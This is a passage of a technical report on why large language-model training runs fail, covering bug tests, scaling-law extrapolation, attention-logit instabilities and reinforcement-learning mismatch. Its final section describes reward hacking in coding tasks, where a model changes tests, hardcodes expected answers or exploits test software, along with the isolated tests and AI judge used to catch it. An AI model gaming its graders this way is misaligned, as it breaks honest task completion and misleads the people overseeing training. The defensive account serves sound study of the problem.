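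New hardware needs new code, which makes such tests more important. When Reflection moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, it found that FlashAttention-4, a fast program for calculating attention, gave incorrect results for the layer dimensions in its early models. Reflection switched to a smaller dimension that more software supported and saw no loss of quality.

A run can be faulty even when each operation is correct, so Reflection also trained a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size, to check that new code or a new cluster left the loss unchanged. Reflection's comparison of losses between clusters, described in the previous section, is particularly good at finding a bias. If the difference at a single step typically varies by 0.01 and the steps are independent, the average over 10,000 steps is accurate to about 0.0001, so a consistent difference of 0.0005 is detectable.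 In practice, neighbouring steps are not fully independent, which makes the test less precise.

Such a comparison can't find a bug that affects both runs. To catch that kind of bug, engineers need an outside reference, such as the SmolLM2 checkpoints that revealed the seed error in SmolLM3.

Collecting enough measurements can be slow. On about 6,000 GPUs, gathering Beam's full set of health statistics initially took 15 seconds, five times as long as a training step. Reflection cut this to about one second by sending many measurements together, and could then record them every 10 steps instead of every 100.

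A leak from later words needs a different test, because it makes the loss look better. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, give a simple one:

1. Take a random sequence of tokens and make a copy with a different last token.
2. Run the model on both sequences.
3. Compare the results at every earlier position, layer by layer.

Changing a later token should leave the results for earlier tokens identical. If they differ, information is leaking from later tokens to earlier ones, and the first layer with a difference contains the fault. Kim and colleagues planted 192 leaks in eight public models, and this test found the right layer every time. Inspecting the attention masks, the settings that block access to later tokens, found none of the leaks because they were elsewhere in the calculation.

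The test also found real leaks in the published code for two models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Both models process text in chunks, and an error in the code let information from one chunk reach the chunk before it. The leaks appeared only in sequences longer than 256 tokens for Zamba2 and 128 for Nemotron-H, so the researchers' standard 48-token test would have missed them. The error may not have been present when the models were originally trained.

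Engineers can check for hardware errors by replaying a training step with the same parameters and data. If the result differs, a chip has probably made a mistake. If every chip gives the same wrong answer, the cause is more likely to be software or data. This test works only if the software is exactly repeatable, which takes effort because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

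Replaying every step would double the compute. Ma and colleagues tried checksums for matrix multiplication, which need less compute, but these did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest adding one spare group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each step. With 100 groups, this would add 1% to the compute. Each corrupted gradient would have a 1 in 100 chance of being checked, so a faulty group would contribute about 100 of them, on average, before the spare group caught it.

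Other methods repeat only suspicious or sensitive work. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for potentially harmful updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. This worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but an alarm based on unusual updates may miss the subtle faults that did the most lasting damage in Xia and colleagues' experiments. Xia and colleagues' system therefore always calculates the attention-steering numbers twice and elsewhere uses checks that need less computation. It slowed training by 1.7% to 6.8%.

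### Whether the list of bugs ever ends

A person Patel spoke to expected new bugs at each new scale, since numerical calculations alone can go wrong in so many ways. Patel had raised the possibility that there are only a few kinds of hidden error, in which case a company could learn to prevent them all and its later runs would go smoothly. He compared this to some people's hope of defeating ageing by curing a handful of diseases.

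The known cases partly support both views. Wrong rounding, leaks, badly chosen random numbers and faulty chips are all familiar problems, and one general test can catch many different bugs. Kim and colleagues began their work after three unrelated mistakes in their own software caused the same kind of leak. Their test would have found all three without anyone knowing the details.

But a larger run can turn harmless code into a bug. A running sum of ones in FP16 is exact with 1,000 chips but wrong with 4,000. Integer overflow, in which a count exceeds the largest number its format can hold, was one cause of failures in Beam's training. SmolLM3's seeds mattered only once the model no longer fit on one GPU. These are all known kinds of mistakes, but a test at the smaller size would not have caught them.

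The number of *kinds* of error may therefore be limited even if the number of bugs is not. Experience should help a company choose its tests, but it has to repeat them at the new size and with the new hardware and software. In practice, that favours the pessimistic view. However, the evidence is limited to a few published cases, and companies have little reason to write about bugs that their tests caught early.

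Small errors are the hardest to rule out. In its trial runs, Reflection could reliably detect only differences of at least 5%. If five changes each contained a bug that made the run 4% worse, the trials could miss all five bugs, which together would make the run 18% worse. Patel's contact therefore stressed that a company needs a disciplined process when it combines many improvements in one run.

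## Design choices that work on small models and fail on large ones

A poor design choice can make a run go badly even if the hardware is sound and the code has no bugs. A company can't try every choice at full size, so it tests them on small models and extrapolates. Some choices that pass these tests waste compute or cause training to fail on a large model.

### How a company plans a run from smaller ones

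Labs usually plan large runs with a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models of increasing size. Reflection built one for Beam, which has 23 billion active parameters, using models with about 300 million to 6 billion. In each comparison, every model trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. Models with fewer than 500 million active parameters gave little useful signal.

Reflection trained its standard recipe at each size and fitted a curve to the results. With the exponent written as a positive number, the curve is

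$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and $c$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent $b$ sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. Reflection accepted a change to the recipe if it reliably saved compute across the ladder without harming stability or benchmark scores. Extended to full size, the curve also forecasts the loss of the final model.

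The ladder has to supply the run's hyperparameters too, the settings that engineers choose before training. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Reflection used the rule

$$\text{best peak learning rate} = K \times N^{-\alpha} \times D^{-0.32} \times B^{0.5}$$

for a model with $N$ active parameters, $D$ training tokens and batches of size $B$. It took the last two exponents from earlier research and fitted $K$ and $\alpha$ to many small runs.

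*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) explains that doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of training steps until the batch reaches a critical size. Beyond that size, adding chips speeds up training less, and training becomes less stable.

### How a small error in the curve grows

Suppose the largest test run reaches a loss of 2.00 and the floor is 1.50. The true exponent is 0.15, but the company estimates 0.16. The table shows how this error affects the company's extrapolations.

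| Compute, relative to the largest test run | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Extra compute needed to reach the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.846 | 1.854 | 17% |
| 100 times | 1.739 | 1.751 | 36% |
| 1,000 times | 1.666 | 1.677 | 58% |

The gap in loss hardly widens after the first hundredfold increase in scale. But loss falls more slowly at larger scales, so closing the gap takes more and more compute.

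A small error in one run can make the exponent this wrong. If the company fits the slope to two runs a hundredfold apart, it is enough for the smaller run to finish at a loss of 2.545 instead of 2.50, for example because of a badly chosen learning rate. Poor tuning of the smaller run makes the curve look steeper and the forecast too optimistic.

An error in the floor can cause an even larger prediction error. In the same example, test runs with 1%, 10% and 100% of the largest test's compute have losses of about 2.498, 2.206 and 2.000. A curve with a floor of 1.60 instead of 1.50 can pass through the first and last points and miss the middle one by only 0.007. At 100 times the largest test's compute, the curve is off by 0.028.

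In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real data. They fitted curves to separate samples of 128 runs each, on models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimated floor varied so much between them.

The same uncertainty can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. The fitted curves predicted that the design that did worse in their tests would eventually win if each design had its own floor, but would never catch up if both shared one. The researchers chose the design that was easier to tune and performed better at scales close to those they had tested.

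A ladder can also leave a question open by design. Some forecasts use separate terms for parameters and tokens, $A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$. If every run uses $k$ tokens per parameter and the two exponents are about equal, the sum becomes

$$\frac{A + Bk^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The runs then determine the numerator but not $A$ and $B$ separately. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the fit ill-conditioned, so tiny errors in the data can change it greatly. This matters most if the company later trains with a different number of tokens per parameter than it used in the ladder.

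Error bars may understate the uncertainty in the company's predictions for a large model. In simulations, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when the scaling curve extends beyond the tested compute.

Still, the loss of a large run can be forecast accurately. Beam's loss matched its prediction, and the open research project Marin published a forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model before training it. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team then published a forecast of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model before training it, and that the final loss was lower.

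A forecast published in advance is better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards, because nobody can quietly leave out a miss. But on the example curve at 100 times the compute, an error of 0.2% is equivalent to about 10% of the run's compute. Marin's two runs also used only $10^{23}$ FLOP each, about 33 times less than Beam's pretraining.

### Learning rates that do not transfer

Reflection's rule implies that a run with 100 times as many tokens needs a peak learning rate 4.4 times lower, if nothing else changes. The Delphi recipe uses almost the same correction, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.32. A company that copies the best rate from a short test would therefore use a rate several times too high in its long run.

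Foreman describes failed attempts to train a model with 80 billion parameters on a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The team picked learning rates from short trial runs, but training broke down within 14 steps with each of three optimisers. One attempt used about 6,100 node-hours. The gradient became infinite one step before the loss did, while the loss still looked flat. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, a common rule, made one run fail at step 7 instead of step 29. Foreman mostly blames the limited precision of BF16 at this model's width, so better tuning alone might not have saved the runs.

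Researchers disagree on whether large models are more sensitive to these settings. Lourie and colleagues found that the share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% for a 4-million-parameter model to 28.1% for one with 134 million. But *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that moving the learning rate away from its best value hurt larger models more.

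Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate a thousandfold and included rates high enough to break training, while Lourie and colleagues varied several settings together and counted good outcomes. Both studies could be right if large models tolerate moderate errors in these settings better than small models do but break down at lower learning rates.

### Gains that shrink or reverse

A new method can also lose its advantage as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers after careful tuning. The best ones, including Muon, trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the long-standing default, but were only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

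This decline may partly reflect how the researchers tuned the larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the gains hold up if engineers adjust the settings properly for each size. A straight-line extrapolation would leave no advantage at about 1.6 billion parameters, but the models tested are too small to make that extrapolation reliable.

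The effect of some changes reverses as models grow. Wortsman and colleagues changed a scaling factor in the attention calculation from $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors it compares. This lowered the loss slightly on their smallest model but raised it on their largest.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the term "scaling gap" for when results from small experiments fail to carry over to production runs. Lourie and colleagues think much of this gap comes from poor tuning at small scale. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not find a usable curve. With 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Such a search takes relatively little compute, because if data and parameters grow together, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

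The evidence is good for models up to 268 million parameters, the largest tested. It does not rule out problems that appear only in models a hundred times that size, or late in a long run.

### When the good data runs out

Small runs use less text, so a shortage can go unnoticed until the full run. Suppose a company has 100 billion tokens of excellent text and makes it 20% of the training mix. A test run on 240 billion tokens uses 48 billion of them without repeating any. The full run, on 24 trillion tokens, would go through the set 48 times. The mix that performed best in the test might therefore be a poor choice for the full run.

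Beam repeated its data much less, but still enough to matter. It trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones and went through its code an average of 2.3 times. Reflection therefore shrank the data available to each small model in proportion to the length of its run. A model that trained on a hundredth of the tokens drew on a hundredth of the text, so it repeated each source about as often as Beam would.

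Changing the data causes another problem for the ladder. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities, but this holds only for models trained on the same data. If two models were trained on different data, the one with the lower loss may be worse at useful tasks.

### Why attention logits grow

Some failures appear only above a certain model size or after a certain number of steps. In a 1,000-step test on a 2-billion-parameter model at Argonne, Muon reached the lowest loss of four optimisers. In a longer run with the same model size but much larger batches, training with Muon diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens.

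One well-understood instability starts in attention. To compare tokens, an attention head computes a vector called a query for each token, and another called a key for each token it can look at. The attention logit is a score for how well they match:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the tokens according to these weights. If two tokens score 2 and 1, they get weights of 73% and 27%. If the scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the first token gets 99.995%.

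At that point the head is in effect copying from a single token. With two tokens, a small change in a score has an effect proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first token's weight. In this example, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.2 to less than 0.00005, so the scores receive almost no gradient and become hard to correct.

The logits can grow quickly because they depend on two sets of learned weights, one for queries and one for keys. If both double, the logits quadruple. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this causes the problem, and found that the queries and keys did grow in their experiments.

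They also reproduced the instability in small models by raising the learning rate. Without a remedy, larger models became unstable at lower learning rates, so a learning rate that is safe in the smaller test models can be unsafe at full size. The instability followed a pattern, which let them use small runs to predict the learning rate at which a larger model would become unstable. They then trained that model and confirmed the prediction.

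The usual remedy is QK-Norm, which rescales each query and key to a standard size before the model compares them. With it, Wortsman and colleagues could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal.

Google had a related problem with PaLM, its 2022 large language model. The scores the model uses to choose the next token drifted away from sensible values, so Google added a small penalty, the z-loss, to prevent this. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the instability in small models, and the same penalty fixed it.

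### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The paper *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it with the Muon optimizer. In earlier tests, models trained with Muon had learned more from the same data than models trained with AdamW.

Moonshot saw the danger in a smaller run, when it used plain Muon to train a model with 9 billion active parameters and 53 billion in total. The model's largest attention logits soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence.

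Moonshot could not use QK-Norm, because Kimi K2 has a memory-saving form of attention that never builds the full keys when the finished model is in use. Capping the logits after the calculation would not stop the underlying products from growing. So the company developed QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights themselves:

1. During each training step, the software records the largest logit $S$ in every attention head.
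2. After the update, it compares $S$ with a threshold $\tau$, which was 100 for Kimi K2.
3. If $S$ is larger, it calculates $\gamma = \tau/S$ and multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each.

If a head's largest logit were 400, $\gamma$ would be 0.25, so the query and key weights would both halve and the logit would fall to 100. QK-Clip doesn't change heads below the threshold. All heads share one part of the keys, so QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and applies the whole correction to the matching part of the query.

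Kimi K2's largest attention logits rose quickly to 100 and fell to a stable range only after about 30% of the training steps. QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7% of the attention heads in the first 70,000 steps. After that, the logits in every head were below 100, so QK-Clip was inactive. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

Nobody trained Kimi K2 at full size without QK-Clip, so nobody knows how badly that run would have gone. The logits stayed at the limit for tens of thousands of steps, which is strong evidence that they would have grown further without it. In a test on a model with 3 billion parameters, a stricter limit of 30 had almost no effect on the loss, so QK-Clip appears to do little harm to training.

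*Kimi K2* also offers a hypothesis for why Muon is more prone to this. AdamW's updates concentrate on a few directions in the weight matrix, while Muon's are equally strong in all directions, so Muon's updates are more likely to reinforce a direction that is already strong.

QK-Clip does not prevent every instability. *Musec* (2026) found that Muon with QK-Clip still oscillated or failed to converge in tests on small models with deliberately harsh settings, including high learning rates. Given those conditions, the results do not contradict the smooth run at Moonshot.

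### Changes that interact

Kimi K2 also shows that two good design choices can cause problems together. Muon made the logits more likely to grow, and the memory-saving attention ruled out QK-Norm, the usual remedy. A company that had tested the attention design only with AdamW, and Muon only with ordinary attention and QK-Norm, could have missed the problem until it combined Muon with the memory-saving attention.

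Gains from different changes can also overlap. Two changes that each raise effective compute by 10% would together raise it by 21% if their effects were independent. But if both work by making training more stable, the second may add nothing once the first is in place. With 20 changes there are 190 pairs, too many to test separately except on tiny models.

Reflection dealt with this by periodically training the next-largest model on the ladder with many accepted changes bundled together. If the result matched the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. This finds bad combinations early, but engineers still have to work out which changes are responsible.

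Testing several changes together also makes it hard to separate their effects. The open model OLMo 2 adopted QK-Norm and moved its normalisation layers at the same time. Training became smoother, but Raschka notes in *QK-Norm* that it's hard to tell how much each change contributed.

### How Marin repaired a run halfway through

Marin trains its models in public, so its 32-billion-parameter run in 2025 left an unusually complete record. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the team trained the model on Google's TPU chips while working mostly on other projects. The recipe was largely scaled up from one that had worked for an 8-billion-parameter model.

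Marin had left out QK-Norm because the 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial were both stable without it. The 32-billion-parameter model had far more loss spikes. Outside advice was divided, and the loss recovered quickly each time, so the team continued training.

It also tried to limit the damage from the spikes. At step 56,400 it lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200 it began limiting unusually large updates and skipped some altogether. The spikes may have become milder, but they continued.

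At around step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not fully recover, though the spike was small in absolute terms. Marin tried skipping the step responsible, and rebuilt the optimiser's internal values from an earlier checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then switched to the Muon optimiser, but that run eventually diverged too.

Finally, the team added QK-Norm to the model, kept the trained weights from step 80,000 and gradually raised the learning rate again. The loss jumped at first but caught up within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. Engineers usually can't easily change a network's structure partway through training, but QK-Norm adds so little to the network that most of what the model had learned was still usable.

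The repair, including the failed experiments, took about 0.03 trillion tokens, or 0.5% of the 6.4 trillion used to train the final model. Starting again would have meant repeating 2.7 trillion tokens, or 42%.

Marin lost much more compute to mistakes in handling data. In the last phase of training, the team discovered that questions from a mathematics benchmark had got into the training text, and that its shuffling method was producing batches of related documents. It discarded that phase and repeated it, using an extra 1.07 trillion tokens, or 17% of the final total.

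The stable 70-billion-parameter trial suggests that size alone did not cause the spikes. Marin still thinks the right hyperparameters might have prevented them without QK-Norm, since Meta apparently trained larger Llama 3 models without it.

### What the usual repairs cost

Engineers can roll back to a checkpoint from before a spike, but they lose the training done since then. *K2 Spike 2* documents a case from the research group LLM360, whose K2 model is unrelated to Kimi K2. A spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted for about 34 checkpoints before the group rolled back. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the rollback discarded more than a sixth of the training done by then. After the restart, a second spike began at checkpoint 186.

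**Skipping data** can do almost no harm. The training run for the small open model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) skipped five updates whenever the gradient passed a limit, which happened twice in about 64,000 steps. But those were isolated odd batches in a stable run. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested a more aggressive version on a 162-million-parameter model with a very high learning rate. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the major spikes but consistently made the final loss worse, evidently because those tokens were worth learning from.

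**Lowering the learning rate** often stabilizes a run without discarding any completed training. But each update then moves the parameters less, so the model may learn less from the remaining tokens. This doesn't affect goodput or MFU, but the final loss is higher than it could have been. The effect is largest early in a run, because most schedules lower the rate towards the end anyway.

Meta used several of these repairs on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model it released in 2022 with a 114-page logbook. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, which summarises the logbook, settings from small models did not always suit the large one. The team abandoned its eleventh run and began a new series of attempts, then repeatedly restarted from checkpoints with different settings, including lower learning rates.

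Leaving the machines idle while deciding what to do was also expensive. The logbook puts the cost at $2,500 an hour for about 1,000 GPUs. At the same price per GPU, pausing 100,000 GPUs for a day to discuss a spike would cost nearly $6 million.

### Recent runs without serious spikes

Training has become more stable since then. Foreman lists OPT-175B with BLOOM and GLM-130B, two other large open models of that period. BLOOM had frequent loss spikes, and GLM-130B's spikes grew worse as training went on. Among later models, Kimi K2 had no loss spikes, and Beam's loss followed its forecast. Instability may no longer be a serious risk for a competent team.

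The successful runs, Kimi K2, Beam and Delphi, all controlled the size of their attention logits. Kimi K2 used QK-Clip, and the other two used QK-Norm. Their developers tested on smaller models first, and at Moonshot a mid-sized run revealed the problem in time. Reflection, which developed Beam, still saw extreme values in attention with QK-Norm, so it added a learned gate that could turn down each head's output. It also found that the assignment of tokens to experts could become unstable late in large runs, and gradually reduced the size of the load-balancing corrections to prevent this.

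So these runs are good evidence that companies can prevent known instabilities, but weaker evidence about the next jump in size. By the $6ND$ rule, Kimi K2's pretraining took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than 1/150 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Successful runs are also more likely to be reported. A company that abandons a run has no model to release and little reason to describe what happened. Marin's spikes are public because the project shares its training curves during a run, before anyone knows how it will end.

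## What goes wrong in large reinforcement learning runs

A model that met its loss forecast in pretraining can still go wrong in reinforcement learning, where the amount of compute used has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Four weeks on the roughly 10,500 GPUs of Beam's run is about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice what its pretraining used.

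In reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during the run, whereas pretraining text is prepared beforehand. A fault in the model, the graders or the software can therefore also spoil the data for later steps.

### The loop and where it stalls

For Beam, Reflection used up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for training. The work runs in a loop:

1. Inference servers run the current model, which attempts tasks. If a task needs a computer, the model's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files.
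2. A grader scores each finished rollout, for example by running tests on the model's code.
3. The trainer gathers scored rollouts into a batch and updates the parameters.
4. The inference servers copy the new parameters from the trainer's memory and carry on.

Reflection's update rule resembles GRPO, a common method that compares several rollouts of the same task. In its simplest form, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the tokens of successful rollouts more likely and those of failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

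Any part of the loop can delay the others. Reflection needed new sandboxes faster than one cluster's control software could create them, so it spread them over more than 20 clusters. In long tasks, the inference servers must read a growing history at every turn. Their caches held over 94% of it, but for much of the run the servers still processed more new input than they generated output. Some rollouts ran out of memory even though they weren't too long, because their text, which was sometimes just repetition, caused the model to route most tokens to a few experts.

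Long rollouts are harder to fix. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but around 2% took over an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. If the whole system had waited for the slowest rollout, a chip with only a 12-minute rollout to run would have been idle 97% of the time.

### Busy chips and stale data

Most large runs therefore train asynchronously. The inference servers keep generating while the trainer works, and the trainer uses whichever rollouts have finished. This keeps the chips busy, but the data is stale, because an older version of the model produced it. Beam's servers switched to new parameters in the middle of a rollout, so one rollout could contain text from several versions. On average, a token was five versions old when the trainer used it.

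Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating generation and training. In one, the servers generate a large batch and the trainer makes several updates from it. In the other, called PipelineRL, the servers generate continuously, and the trainer pauses if it gets too many steps ahead. A limit of eight steps worked best. Both methods approached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL needed less compute to get there because fewer chips sat idle.

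The right balance depends on the tasks, which change during a run. Reflection started more rollouts when the trainer was short of data and fewer when the data became too old. Starting more rollouts than the servers could handle only made each one slower. The largest source of staleness was that some rollouts of a task took much longer than others, so they ran on different versions of the model.

Reflection also set a deadline for each type of task and discarded rollouts that missed it. This limits waiting but wastes the compute already used on the discarded rollouts. It may also remove too many hard problems from the training data, if those take longest.

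### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

The inference servers and the trainer usually run different software, each built to do a different job fast. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round them at different points, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* reports an engineer's view that this difference is harmless when a company serves users but matters a great deal in training.

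Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability that the inference software gives to a rollout $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the trainer gives it. The trainer needs an average over rollouts drawn from $\pi$, but the rollouts it receives come from $\mu$. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each rollout:

$$\text{gradient} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

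Here $A(y)$ is the advantage and $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. Without the ratio, the gradient is biased.

Suppose the trainer gives a certain first word a probability of 10% and the inference software gives it 12%. Out of 1,000 rollouts, about 120 will start with that word, instead of the 100 expected from the trainer's probabilities. The update gives those rollouts 20% too much influence. Weighting each of them by 10/12, and each of the other 880 by 90/88, restores the trainer's ratio of 100 to 900.

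Real differences are much smaller, but they accumulate over long rollouts. In Beam's run, the two probabilities of a token differed by an average of 0.85%, including the effect of stale data. If such errors were independent and roughly normally distributed, the ratio for a 10,000-token rollout would typically be off by a factor of about three.

With asynchronous training, the ratio for each token has two parts, which *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates:

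$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

The update ratio reflects how much the model has changed since it produced the rollout, while the mismatch ratio reflects only the difference in software. Standard GRPO calculates the update ratio and limits its effect when it is too far from 1, but it leaves out the mismatch ratio, which amounts to assuming that the two programs agree.

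A mixture of experts makes the disagreement worse. The router keeps only the highest-scoring experts, so a tiny rounding difference can change which experts it picks. The token then passes through different parameters, which can change the result far more than the rounding did. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a software system for this kind of training, notes that this can happen separately at every layer and for every token. Beam has 49 layers with experts. If each layer had a 0.1% chance of choosing differently, nearly 5% of tokens would go through different experts in at least one layer.

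### Tests of higher precision and reweighting

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the coarse rounding of the BF16 number format. FP16 is more precise, so the training and inference programs are more likely to round to the same result. FP16 could therefore be the better choice here, although it may have caused GPT-4's summation bug.

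They tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. To make sure that failure would reflect the training method, they used only 1,460 mathematics problems that the model already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound method should be able to bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%. They ran the main comparisons in two software frameworks:

| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Result |
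|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no mismatch correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, capped weight for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, one weight per rollout, extreme cases dropped | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Simple update with one weight per rollout | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The results in BF16 reflect a tradeoff between bias and variance. A separate weight for each token corrects the probability of choosing that token but not the probability of reaching that point in the text, so some bias remains. A single weight for the whole rollout removes the bias but varies widely, because it multiplies thousands of small errors together. FP16 made the mismatch over a whole rollout about 24 times smaller, and even the simple method then worked. The corrections to GRPO also require an extra forward pass, which is about a quarter of the trainer's arithmetic.

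The mismatch grew before a run collapsed. Some tokens became almost certain in one program and almost impossible in the other, even though both used the same parameters. Qi and colleagues don't know why, but a company could use the growing mismatch as a warning.

FP16 also helped in tests on a dense model with 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. But it can't represent numbers above about 65,500, which Qi and colleagues acknowledge could cause trouble in very large models. Raising the precision of only the inference software to FP32 also stopped the collapse, but made inference nearly three times slower.

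Using FP32 only where errors matter most takes less compute. Khatri and colleagues used it in both programs for the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, and the estimated ceiling on the model's success rate rose from 52% to 61%. When they removed FP32 from their full recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model reached about the same ceiling, but a larger mixture of experts did worse. The size of the gain therefore depends on what else the recipe does to control the mismatch. In Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection also used FP32 for the last layer and for the running sum that passes between layers.

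*Beyond Precision* (2026) found that reweighting sometimes only postponed the collapse, and it proposes adjusting the learning rate during the run instead. Other developers try to make the two programs agree exactly, an approach that *FP8-RL* (2026) lists among the remedies. Qi and colleagues consider this approach promising but laborious, and doubt that the same fixes would work with other models and software.

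### Replaying the choice of experts

For mixtures of experts, the most direct remedy is to record which experts processed each token during the rollout and make the trainer use the same ones. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important stability change specific to these models. ZAYA1 sends each token to a single expert, so if the trainer picks a different one, the entire expert calculation changes.

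The records take up a lot of space. For each token, Miles stores one 32-bit number for every chosen expert in every layer. For a model like Beam, with eight chosen experts in each of 49 layers, that is about 1.6 kilobytes per token, or 157 megabytes for a rollout of 100,000 tokens.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) tested replay in asynchronous training. The best combination, which used an update rule called GSPO, scored 34.0 when the data was one step old and 33.1 when it was eight steps old, with no sign of a later collapse. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove replay was the reason for this stability.

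Replay can introduce its own bias, because the trainer improves the model as if the old experts were fixed, but the finished model will use whichever experts its router selects. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) raises this objection, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses how the bias affects the gradient. The problem grows as the router changes, so *PR2* (2026) tries to predict which experts the router will soon select and uses them during the rollout.

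*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) does not restrict the choice of experts but gives less weight to tokens whose routing has changed a lot. Allowing weights as low as 0.2 slowed learning, while minimums of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well.

Reflection combined replay with freezing the router's parameters throughout reinforcement learning. The choice of experts could still change because training continued to update earlier layers, but more slowly than if the router had been updated too.

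Another mismatch came from how the servers sampled tokens. They drew only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 99% of the probability, because a rare token might derail a long rollout. The trainer had to calculate its probabilities over the same shortened list, or they would not have matched the ones the servers sampled from.

The KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, was 0.000087 per token just after a restart, when the data was fresh. Its median during the run was 0.00022, so stale data apparently caused more of Beam's remaining mismatch than the software did.

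### Graders that reward the wrong thing

A stable run can still teach the model the wrong behaviour. In coding tasks, a model can pass the tests by reward hacking, for example by changing the tests, writing the expected answers into its code or exploiting a weakness in the testing software.

Even rare exploits can dominate the training signal on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task properly in 1% of rollouts and exploits a weak test in 5%. Five out of six rewards then go to the exploit, and every update makes it more common. The reward curve rises as it would in a good run, much as pretraining loss improves when information leaks from later words.

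Reflection ran the tests on a separate machine so the model could not tamper with them. A second AI model, the judge, then examined solutions that passed. If the judge found a hack, the solution earned no credit for correctness. Reflection had to update the judge's instructions during the run as the model discovered new exploits. If the judge was unavailable, the rollout counted as a failure. This discarded some good work but avoided rewarding unchecked solutions.

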